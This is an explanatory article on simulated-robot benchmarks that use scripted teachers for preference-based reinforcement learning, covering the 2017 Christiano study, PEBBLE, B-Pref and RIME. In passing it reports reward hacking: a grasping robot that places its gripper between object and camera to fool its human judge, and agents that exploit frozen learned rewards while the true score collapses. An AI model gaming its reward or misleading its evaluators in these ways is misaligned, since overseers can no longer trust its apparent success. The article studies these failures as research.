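# MuJoCo locomotion benchmarks with synthetic preferences as a testbed for reinforcement learning from human feedback

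## What these benchmarks are and why researchers use them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. People compare two examples of its behavior at a time and pick the better one. A second program turns those choices into a numerical score, and the system trains to raise that score. Most readers will know the method from chatbots, but much of the research on it uses simulated robots, such as a single leg that hops, a two-legged walker, a flat running "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The simulations run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move when motors turn their joints and their feet strike the ground.

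In most of these experiments, a short script compares clips of the robot's behaviour in place of a person. Each robot task comes with a built-in reward, a formula that scores every moment of behaviour. The script adds up that reward over two clips and labels the higher-scoring clip as better. The agent learns from these labels without access to the formula, which the researchers use to grade it after training. Researchers call the script a scripted teacher and its labels synthetic preferences, and those in robot control usually call the whole approach preference-based reinforcement learning. These experiments are popular, but it is less clear how much they can establish about learning from real people or training language models.

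### One robot in detail

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents the current version, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, connected by three hinges. The goal is to hop to the right. Time advances in steps of 0.008 seconds. At each step the agent receives an observation of 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. The observation does not include how far Hopper has travelled. The agent then outputs an action, which consists of three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each hinge. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. In this research it is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

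After each action, the simulator computes a reward from three terms. Hopper gets 1 point for being "healthy", which roughly means upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty for using the motors hard, equal to a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. An upright Hopper moving at 2 metres per second with all three motors at full strength therefore gets 1 + 2 − 0.003 = 2.997 for that step. The penalty can never exceed 0.003, so in practice the reward depends almost entirely on staying upright and moving forward quickly.

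An episode is one attempt, lasting 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, unless a termination condition ends it early. Hopper's episode stops if the torso sinks to a height of 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, in either direction. It also stops if any other number in the observation reaches an extreme value. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A Hopper that stands still for the full episode collects about 1,000, and one that moves forward at 2 metres per second throughout collects about 3,000. If it falls at step 100, its return includes only the rewards up to that point.

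An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm receives a reward after every step and shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. Preference-based methods replace that reward signal with comparisons.

### The training loop

Nearly all later work follows the loop set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The loop starts with the agent acting in the simulator under its current policy while the program records its behaviour. At first the policy is random, and Hopper mostly twitches and falls over. Christiano and colleagues drew a quarter of their robot comparisons from this stage. Because comparing clips of flailing provides little information, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a widely used successor, added a warm-up phase in which the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already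 visited. The first clips then show a wider range of behaviour.

Next, the program cuts short clips from the recordings and pairs them. In the 2017 robot experiments, each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot. The pairs can be random, but many methods select useful ones. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most.

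Then the teacher labels each pair. The simplest scripted teacher is the oracle teacher. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark built for this kind of research, define it by a single inequality. Write r(s, a) for the true reward of taking action a in state s, and let each clip run for H steps. The oracle prefers clip 1 if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^1, a_t^1) > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^2, a_t^2)$$

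and prefers clip 2 otherwise. Take two 50-step clips of Hopper, one moving at 2 metres per second and one standing still. Their true rewards add up to about 150 and 50, and the oracle picks the first. The label carries the order and nothing else. A pair scoring 150 and 149 would get exactly the same label. (B-Pref also supplies teachers that make errors at a chosen rate.)

The fourth stage fits a reward network to the labels. This network takes an observation and an action and outputs one number, the learned reward, written r̂. Nobody has told it what any single step is worth, so it needs some assumption that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 as

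$$\hat{P}[1 \succ 2] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^2, a_t^2)\right)}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the network currently gives the first clip a summed reward of 3.2 and the second 2.7. Then exp(3.2) is about 24.5 and exp(2.7) about 14.9, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is 24.5 / 39.4, or about 0.62. Training compares that prediction with the actual label through the cross-entropy loss:

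$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left( \mu_1 \log \hat{P}[1 \succ 2] + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}[2 \succ 1] \right)$$

The values of μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the teacher preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 if it preferred the second, and one half each for a tie. This pair adds −log 0.62, or about 0.47, to the loss if the teacher preferred the first clip, and about 0.97 if it preferred the second. In either case, the optimiser adjusts the network to give the teacher's label a higher probability. Widening the gap between the clips from 0.5 to 2 in favour of the preferred one would reduce the loss on this pair to about 0.13.

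The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so clips scored 103.2 and 102.7 would give the same probability, 0.62. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the zero point of the learned reward, and Christiano and colleagues normalized the network's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a teacher who often picks the worse clip when two are close, but the oracle never does. Once the network ranks every pair correctly, multiplying all its outputs by ten lowers the loss further, so the oracle's labels do not determine the scale either. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues put a hard limit on the size of the output to try to make reward learning more stable.

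The agent trains on the learned reward as if it were the true one. In principle, any reinforcement learning algorithm will work, but the reward keeps changing as labels come in. Christiano and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, which is robust but wastes data by discarding old experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience, and recalculates the reward for every stored step whenever the reward network changes. The program then cuts new clips from the improved policy's behaviour, and the cycle repeats until the query budget runs out. On its walking tasks, B-Pref's budgets range from 500 comparisons, in sessions of 50, to 2,000, in sessions of 200.

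Finally, the researchers evaluate the agent by running it, adding up the true reward over each episode, and reporting the average, called the true return. A high true return means that the agent has done well on a reward it was never given.

### Putting returns on a common scale

A raw return means little without a reference point, and the field has two common ones. B-Pref divides by the return of an agent that trained directly on the true reward:

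$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-based agent}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the true reward}}$$

A value of 1 means that an agent trained on comparisons performs as well as one trained on the true reward. The ratio can go above 1. Christiano and colleagues had already seen preference-trained agents slightly outscore agents trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward was easier to learn from.

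The other scale comes from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour for training agents that cannot practise in the simulator. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, define it with two anchors:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

Scores are normalised so that an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random gets 0 and an expert gets 100. For the MuJoCo walking and hopping tasks, the expert is a soft actor-critic agent trained on the true reward. This scale is still standard in work on learning from recorded data. In Fu and colleagues' tables, the Hopper expert returns 3,234.3, and the normalised scores imply a return of about −20 for random actions. A Hopper that stood still for a full episode and collected 1,000 would therefore score about 31 (100 × 1,020 / 3,254). Agents can also score above 100,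 and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 111.3 on a Hopper dataset that mixes expert and mediocre behaviour.

For Hopper the two scales nearly agree, because the random agent's return is close to zero. They can differ more on tasks where it is further from zero. If random behaviour earned 200 on some task, the reference agent 1,000 and the agent under test 600, B-Pref's ratio would be 0.6 (60%), while D4RL's score would be 50. Both measures also depend on the quality of the reference agent, and a badly tuned one makes every agent measured against it look better.

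### Gym tasks and DeepMind Control tasks

Two families of tasks run on MuJoCo, and their robots have confusingly similar names. The older family comes from OpenAI Gym, whose maintained successor, Gymnasium, includes the Farama Foundation's version of Hopper. Christiano and colleagues used Gym tasks, and so does D4RL. The second family is the DeepMind Control Suite, which PEBBLE and B-Pref use for their walking tasks. Tassa, Doron and colleagues designed the suite (*DeepMind Control Suite*, 2018) so that learning curves from different tasks would be easy to compare. Every benchmark task in it gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns fall between 0 and 1,000.

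| | Hopper in Gym | Hopper in the DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Motor controls | 3 | 4 |
| Numbers observed | 11 | 15 |
| Starting position | Upright, with slight random variation | Random configuration |
| Tasks | Hop forward | Stand; hop |
| Reward per step | 1 for being upright, plus speed, minus motor charge | Between 0 and 1, for torso height (stand) or height and speed (hop) |
| When an episode ends | On a fall, or after 1,000 steps | After 1,000 steps only |

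Returns for the cheetah can differ widely between suites. In the Control Suite, its reward at each step is its speed divided by ten, capped at 1, so the maximum return is 1,000. D4RL's expert gets a return of 12,135 on Gym's HalfCheetah.

The difference in how episodes end matters more than the difference in scale. Control Suite tasks have no terminal states, and *dm_control* (2020), the paper on the wider software package, keeps this convention. In Gym, a fall ends the episode early, which gives the agent information about the goal that didn't come from the teacher. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these early endings from their Gym tasks and substituted a penalty that the agent had to learn about from comparisons. Some later studies don't do this, so the returns that two papers report on "Hopper" may come from rather different problems.

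### Why a script stands in for the person

Researchers use synthetic preferences mainly because they make success measurable. If a person has a goal in mind but no formula for it, the only way to judge the trained agent is to watch it. Christiano and colleagues had such a goal when they trained Hopper to do a backflip, and the evidence they could offer was a video. If the preferences come from a known reward, anyone can check whether the agent earns a high return on that reward, as it should. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly says that benchmarks are important in this field because evaluations are hard to reproduce when the objective is unknown and people are in the loop.

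A known reward also helps researchers find out why an agent fails. If an agent does badly with human labels, the fault could lie with the labels, the reward network or the reinforcement learning algorithm. When a script generates the labels, researchers can keep them free of errors and vary the rest. They can train a second agent on the true reward to see how well the algorithm does when it doesn't have to infer the reward. They can also train the reward network on the exact total reward for each clip, which no human could supply, to measure how much performance drops when the network learns only from comparisons.

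Scripted labels are also free and immediate. The contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds over an average comparison. Because results in this field vary from run to run, B-Pref averages over ten runs. At 2,000 comparisons per run, human labellers would need between 17 and 28 hours to produce the 20,000 labels behind a single line on a graph, and B-Pref plots such results for two algorithms, several tasks and six kinds of teacher. Labour was already a large part of the expense in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run of their experiments on Atari video games cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

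Synthetic preferences also let researchers set the error rate. B-Pref's "Mistake" teacher, for example, flips each label with probability 0.1. Researchers can test whether a method still works when some labels are wrong by changing that probability and holding everything else fixed. With human labellers, the error rate is unknown, and it drifts as people get tired or change their minds about what they are looking for.

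Researchers also use MuJoCo because simulated robots do not break and the simulation runs much faster than real time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 900 human comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Fu and colleagues chose simulators for D4RL because testing each new policy on a physical system is hard to standardise between laboratories. They judged that estimating a policy's quality from old recordings was not yet reliable either, because a new policy takes actions that the recordings do not contain. With a simulator, anyone can run the policy and measure how well it performs. B-Pref's experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, with eight processor cores, so a student could feasibly do this research.

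Researchers still use the set-up because of these conveniences. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) studies how to serve many users with different tastes. It simulates populations of up to 100 users, each with a preferred speed for HalfCheetah or Hopper. Recruiting a hundred people whose preferences about HalfCheetah's speed were different and precisely known would be close to impossible. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also uses scripted users who disagree with one another, on HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Both papers take their labelling errors from B-Pref. When papers do include human labellers, they tend to use them on a small scale. *LEMUR* (2026) relies mainly on scripted teachers and adds a check in which its authors each labelled 200 pairs in under 30 minutes.

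### The price of a known goal

These benchmarks depend on using the same reward function to generate the preference labels and to score the trained policy. A high true return therefore shows that the method recovered enough of the function to do well on it, but it cannot show that the function describes what anybody wants.

In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues trained a Control Suite Walker on the benchmark's own reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. The reward depends on forward speed and on keeping the torso upright at a certain height, but not on how many legs the Walker uses. They then used 200 comparisons from a human to train a Walker that used both legs. Because the one-legged walk already earned the maximum score, an oracle teacher would have had no basis for preferring the two-legged walk, and the final evaluation would not have scored it higher.

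Christiano and colleagues distinguished tasks where the reward is known, so performance can be measured, from tasks where it is unknown, where they saw their method's practical use. Scripted experiments cover only the first kind and leave out some of the ways human feedback goes wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so the person watching the video thought it had succeeded. A script that reads positions and velocities directly from the simulator does not rely on the camera view, so scripted experiments cannot reproduce this error.

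## The first experiments, with scripted and human labels side by side

Researchers had trained agents from comparisons before 2017, but on much smaller problems. The closest earlier systems controlled robots with four degrees of freedom or worked in small grid-like worlds, and they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked features. Their teachers compared whole episodes, whereas Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and so gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human labour. They wanted to know whether an agent that never received the reward could do nearly as well as one that did, and how many labels that would take.

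### The design

They took eight MuJoCo tasks from Gym. Hopper, Walker, Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer have to travel. Reacher is an arm that has to keep its tip near a target, and the remaining two tasks involve balancing either one pendulum or two. Besides removing the early endings, Christiano and colleagues dropped the charge for using the motors, which nobody can see in a video. On each task they then trained agents in five ways:

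| What the agent learned from | Labels | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | None | 5 |
| Scripted teacher | 350 | 5 |
| Scripted teacher | 700 | 5 |
| Scripted teacher | 1,400 | 5 |
| Human labellers | 700 | 1 |

The agent learned with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. The three reward networks each had two layers of 64 units. Each network trained on its own random resample of the labels, so their outputs differed somewhat. The agent received the average of their normalised outputs as its reward.

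Christiano and colleagues also changed the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for careless answers. They assumed that the teacher picks at random 10% of the time, which turns the predicted probability into

$$P[1 \succ 2] = 0.9\,\hat{P}[1 \succ 2] + 0.05$$

Under the plain formula, a large gap in summed reward gives the "wrong" answer a probability close to zero, so a single labelling mistake can produce an enormous loss and shift the network towards fitting that mistake. With the change, no predicted probability falls below 0.05, so no label adds more than −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss.

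After an initial batch from the untrained policy, the labels arrived at a falling rate, proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000) after T steps of experience. The rate had halved by step 2 million and fallen to a quarter of its initial value by step 6 million. The network therefore got most of its labels early, when it had learned least, but it still received some as the robot's behaviour changed.

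### Scripted labels against the true reward

On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 scripted labels performed nearly as well on average as agents trained on the true reward, but their training was less stable and varied more between runs. Across the whole study, which also covered Atari games, the teacher gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience.

With 1,400 labels, the agents did slightly better than if they had been trained on the true reward. This is odd, because the labels are derived from the true reward and contain only a little of its information. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward might be better "shaped", meaning that it gives credit for steps on the way to success as well as for success itself. Each label applies to a whole clip. If Hopper crouches and then leaps forward, the built-in reward gives credit for the speed of the leap, while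 the network is trained only on which clip was preferred, so it may learn to reward the crouch too. An agent could learn more easily from that reward.

In the anonymous reviews posted online by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer found this unsatisfying, thought scripted labels ought to do strictly worse than the reward behind them, and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another reviewer wanted to know how closely the learned reward matched the true one. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues offer two more mundane explanations: a change in the relative scale of the rewards, and their use of entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. They had added that bonus when training on the learned reward, so the two kinds of agent may have differed in how much they explored as well as in what they were rewarded for. Training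 the comparison agents with the same bonus and a rescaled true reward would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such run. The small advantage at 1,400 labels is therefore poor evidence that agents learn better from comparisons than from a reward formula.

### Human labels

The human labellers were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and worked from a sentence or two of instructions. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break near-ties. They could also call a tie. If they clicked "can't tell", the program discarded the pair. At the contractors' usual pace, 700 labels take between 35 minutes and an hour.

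Christiano and colleagues report that human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. At half the efficiency, 700 human labels are equivalent to about 350 scripted ones.

Ant was the exception, with human labels clearly beating scripted ones. The instructions told people to judge first by whether the robot was standing upright, and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. Ant's built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for learning. The people and the script therefore used different criteria. A script that checked posture first and speed second might have done just as well as the contractors. Without that test, the Ant result is better evidence of the effect of the instructions than of the value of human judgement.

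On the Atari games, human labels usually did about as well as the same number of scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as a scripted set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues list mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of work as possible reasons. The uneven pace could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. On the driving game Enduro, human labels did better. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes anyone, so a script based on the score has little to compare, whereas people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car.

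### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, retraining on the robot tasks with 700 scripted labels and five runs per variant.

Choosing pairs at random, instead of picking those on which the three reward networks' predictions differed most, did not reliably hurt performance. On some tasks the selection rule made performance worse. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up on nine games, dropped the rule because it did no better than random choice and slowed training. Another variant used one reward network instead of three. Its results are harder to interpret because it also had to choose pairs at random, since a single network gives no other predictions to compare.

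Matching the original results by comparing single frames instead of clips would have taken many more labels. Longer clips gave the network more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, so cutting the length below a second or two saved almost no time. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which viewing time still grew in proportion to length.

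In the most surprising variant, the network learned to predict each clip's exact total reward, by minimising the squared error, instead of learning which clip was better. This gave it more information but worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards vary so much in size. If the network is 10% off on a clip worth 200, the squared error is 400, but if it is 10% off on a clip worth 10, the squared error is 1. The fit then depends mostly on the high-scoring clips and can miss the differences between poor ones, which an agent needs early in training. Comparisons avoid this because only the order counts. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither approach was consistently better.

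### Why the labels have to keep coming

The variant that gathered all its labels at the start did badly, which is probably the paper's most important result for later work.

If the teacher labels 700 pairs of Hopper clips before training begins, nearly all the clips will show a robot twitching and toppling over. The reward network learns to distinguish a slow topple from a fast one, and perhaps that lurching right is better than lurching left. As the policy improves, Hopper spends more time in states for which the network has no labels, such as upright and moving at speed. The network's predictions are unreliable there, and some are too high. Because reinforcement learning maximizes the predicted reward, the policy moves towards those overestimates. The learned reward rises while the true return may stall or fall.

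If the teacher is still labelling, new labels tend to correct the errors. The strange behaviour appears in new clips, the teacher ranks it below ordinary hopping, and the updated network gives it a lower score.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the problem to a shift in the states the agent visits, which means the network captures only part of the true reward. In their clearest example, from the Atari game Pong, when labels were collected only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. An untrained Pong player loses most of its points, so the early clips presumably contained many lost points and very few won ones.

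Early labelling is only part of the problem. Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from successful Atari runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. Although these networks had received labels throughout training, including on good play, the new agents did not do significantly better than the original set-up in any game, and in three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) they did much worse. They found loopholes that raised the learned reward while the game score collapsed. The old labels covered the situations the first agent had encountered, and a new agent can reach others. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation of this kind only when the feedback was frozen, although with continuing labels they still saw temporary dips, especially when some labels were wrong.

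### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to do a backflip using the same settings as in the other robot experiments. One or more of the authors supplied the 900 comparisons, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the move. They also taught Cheetah to run on one leg, using 800 comparisons.

The benchmark has no reward for a backflip, so people had to judge the result by eye. OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a reward based on how fast the torso rotates backwards. It produced a flip, but they thought that flip was much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. Scoring both robots with the handwritten reward would not show which flip was better, because training on that reward produced the clumsier one.

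Judging by eye also does not show how often training works. *rl-teacher*, an open-source implementation of the system, comes with videos of a backflipping Hopper and a Walker doing ballet, all of them cherry-picked, according to its documentation. The videos show that the method can produce such behaviour, but they can't be used to estimate its success rate.

### What a single human run can show

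The study gave good evidence that the method was feasible and needed few labels. The results with scripted labels were consistent across eight robots, with five runs each. The results with human labels support the same conclusion, because agents with no other information about their goal learned to run on several tasks, which is unlikely to happen by luck.

The comparison between people and the script is much weaker. It sets one human run against an average of five scripted runs, and reinforcement learning can give very different results when only the random seed changes. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a programmer's account of rebuilding this system over about eight months, reports that settings that had worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded in only one of three repeat runs. With one human run per task, we can't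 tell whether "half as efficient" reflects the labels or an unlucky seed.

The human runs also differed in who labelled the clips and on what schedule. One author labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, and contractors labelled the rest. On Hopper, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, which Christiano and colleagues blame for that curve's irregular progress. Every ablation used scripted labels, so the study does not show whether clip length or the choice of pairs matters in the same way when a person gives the labels.

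### From robots to language models

Several of the same researchers then applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the policy and replaced the clips with short passages of its writing. They again began with a scripted teacher, a program that rated how positive a passage sounded, and needed 20,000 to 60,000 of its labels to do nearly as well as training on the rating directly. They then trained a model on 5,000 human comparisons, and labellers preferred it to the one trained on the program's ratings 77% of the time.

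Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether people had to keep supplying labels during training. For writing in a given style, it made no difference. For summaries, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh labels about two thirds of the time, but Ziegler and colleagues cautioned that a similar gap in their automatic scores might be largely noise, since repeating runs with human labellers was expensive. Continuous labelling also made software faults hard to trace and careless labellers hard to catch in time. They recommended working in batches, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did so. People label a batch of summaries, the reward model trains on their choices, the policy trains against the reward model, and the cycle can repeat.

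*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied human feedback to a much wider range of requests, and Christiano and Leike were again among its authors. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a textbook on the language-model version. Robot researchers have stayed close to the original method. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* uses a reward network of the 2017 type, which scores one step at a time, and still calls it the standard architecture.

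## Experiments with simulated teachers that make errors

The scripted teacher in the 2017 experiments made no mistakes, and the human labellers made an unknown number. Researchers can study the effect of mistakes in a controlled way by programming them into a scripted teacher. Most studies that do this use PEBBLE or a method built on it.

### PEBBLE

Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to need fewer comparisons and less simulator time than the 2017 system. Its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, includes a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The critic learns from stored rewards, which become outdated as the network that produced them changes. For example, if the reward network at first overrates lurching to the right and later labels correct it, the old lurches are still stored with inflated rewards, and the critic continues to learn from them.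 PEBBLE prevents this by recalculating the stored rewards, a step called relabelling.

In the warm-up phase, the artificial reward for a state is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{k}$ is the k-th closest state in the store. If the Hopper agent keeps twitching in one spot, many stored states are close by, so the reward is low. The agent gets a higher reward by reaching positions and speeds it hasn't tried. Ibarz and colleagues had dealt with uninformative early clips on Atari by starting from human demonstrations, which are expensive to collect.

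Lee and colleagues tested how much each part contributed by adding the parts one at a time on Quadruped, a four-legged robot in the Control Suite, with 1,400 labels. Relabelling improved performance significantly. Adding the warm-up made learning faster still and raised the final return.

### How B-Pref generates errors

An oracle teacher supplied the scripted labels in those tests. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues argued that this was unrealistic and wrote a script that can go wrong in several ways. Given two clips, it works through four steps:

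1. If both clips have a summed true reward below a threshold δ_skip, it discards the pair.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, using the probability below.
4. It then flips that choice with probability ε.

The probability in step 3 is a Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings, β and γ:

$$P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^2, a_t^2)\right)}$$

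Lee and colleagues call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the teacher tosses a coin, and as β grows it approaches the oracle. The discount γ gives less weight to earlier steps, to imitate someone who mostly remembers the end of a clip. B-Pref's six teachers each use the oracle's settings with at most one change:

| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always prefers the higher-scoring clip |
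| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs more often when the scores are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Flips one label in ten, whatever the scores |
| Skip | δ_skip above zero | Discards pairs in which both clips score badly |
| Equal | δ_equal above zero | Calls a tie when the scores are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step's weight is about half a percent of the last step's.

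Lee and colleagues set both thresholds at a tenth of the true reward that the current policy earns in an average clip, so the thresholds rise as the agent improves. If an agent's return is 600 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 30 and both thresholds are 3. The Skip teacher then discards a pair if both clips score below 3, and the Equal teacher labels the pair a tie if the scores are less than 3 apart.

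### What B-Pref found

Only two of B-Pref's four tasks involve locomotion, with the simulated robots Walker and Quadruped having to walk. In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their version of the 2017 system. PrefPPO uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO that also learns only from fresh experience. Both methods used the warm-up phase and the same rule for choosing pairs, so the comparison mostly tests how much reusing old experience helps. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, with its largest leads on the robot-arm tasks.

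Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic ones. The result for the Stochastic teacher is striking because its errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is also the model used to train the reward network. Modeling the errors correctly did not make up for the information lost to them, at least on the walking tasks with budgets of up to 2,000 labels.

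Lee and colleagues also tried softening the labels, which is related to the 2017 allowance for careless answers. They trained the network on labels of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, so that it would fit individual labels less closely. This produced marginal gains on Walker with the Mistake teacher.

On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the Oracle. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later reported average returns for PEBBLE of 620 with the Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. The Oracle probably did worse because its labels ignore how much better one clip is than the other, which pushes the network to separate clips of nearly equal value. A tie pushes it to score them alike. But these averages come from five runs each, and the Oracle runs had a standard deviation of 194. MRN, another method in the same study, did slightly better with the Oracle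 (683) than with Equal (667) or Skip (653), so the advantage may depend on the learning method as well as on the labels.

On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues also found that two rules for choosing pairs by uncertainty did better than random choice. One picked pairs on which several reward networks disagreed, and the other picked pairs for which a single network's prediction was close to 50%. Picking pairs that were as different from one another as possible did no better than random choice and took longer. The Equal teacher judged more pairs as ties under the uncertainty rules than under the other rules, but the uncertainty rules still led to higher returns. Christiano and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from choosing pairs by disagreement, but they used different robots and a different learning algorithm.

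Lee and colleagues varied the timing of the labels, comparing a constant number per session with schedules that started at double that number and fell, or started at half and rose. On most tasks, neither changing schedule gave a big gain over the constant one. This is consistent with the 2017 finding that collecting every label at the start works badly, because all three schedules spread the labels throughout training.

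### Why β = 1 is not an error rate

The Mistake teacher gets 10% of its labels wrong on any task. The Stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the clips. For β = 1 and γ = 1, the probability of choosing the worse clip is

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the difference in summed true reward. If Δ is 0.5, the teacher is wrong 38% of the time. If Δ is 10, it is wrong about once in 22,000 pairs.

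Δ depends on clip length. If one clip earns 0.01 more reward per step than another, Δ is 0.5 after 50 steps and 1 after 100 steps. Doubling the clip length therefore reduces the error rate from 38% to 27%, even though the behaviour and the teacher are the same.

The scale of the reward matters just as much. Gym's Hopper has a built-in reward that includes the speed at every step, so the total rewards of two 50-step clips, one at 2 metres per second and the other at 1.8, differ by 10. A teacher with β = 1 almost never errs on this pair. In the Control Suite's cheetah task, the reward is a tenth of the speed, so the totals at the same speeds differ by 1 and the teacher picks the slower clip 27% of the time. Of two papers that both report results for β = 1, one may therefore have tested nearly perfect labels and the other very poor ones.

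The error rate also changes during training. In the Control Suite, an untrained robot often earns close to zero at every step, so its clips have similar total rewards and the Stochastic teacher labels them almost at random. Later clips vary more, and the labels become more reliable. A rule that selects pairs with similar predicted scores may raise the error rate again. B-Pref's thresholds for skipping and ties adjust to the agent's return, but β stays at 1. Reporting the proportion of wrong labels would make such experiments easier to compare. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* does something similar by reporting its two noise levels as the share of labels that the noise changed.

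### Filtering out random errors

Cheng and colleagues built RIME to cope with the Mistake teacher. It extends PEBBLE with a filter for labels that conflict strongly with the network's current prediction. Such labels are suspect because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors.

RIME measures the conflict by the loss on a label, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that label. If the network gives every correct label a probability of at least 0.9, flipping one of those labels would give it a probability of at most 0.1 and a loss of at least 2.3. More generally, if no correct label has a loss above ρ, a flipped one has a loss of at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2. RIME takes ρ from the labels it accepted as correct at the previous update and adds a margin, because the loss on correct labels also jumps when the robot starts doing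 something new. The margin shrinks as training goes on.

RIME trains the network on labels whose loss falls below this threshold. If the loss exceeds 6.9, meaning that the network assigned the label a probability of less than one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on the result. It leaves out labels whose loss falls between the two values.

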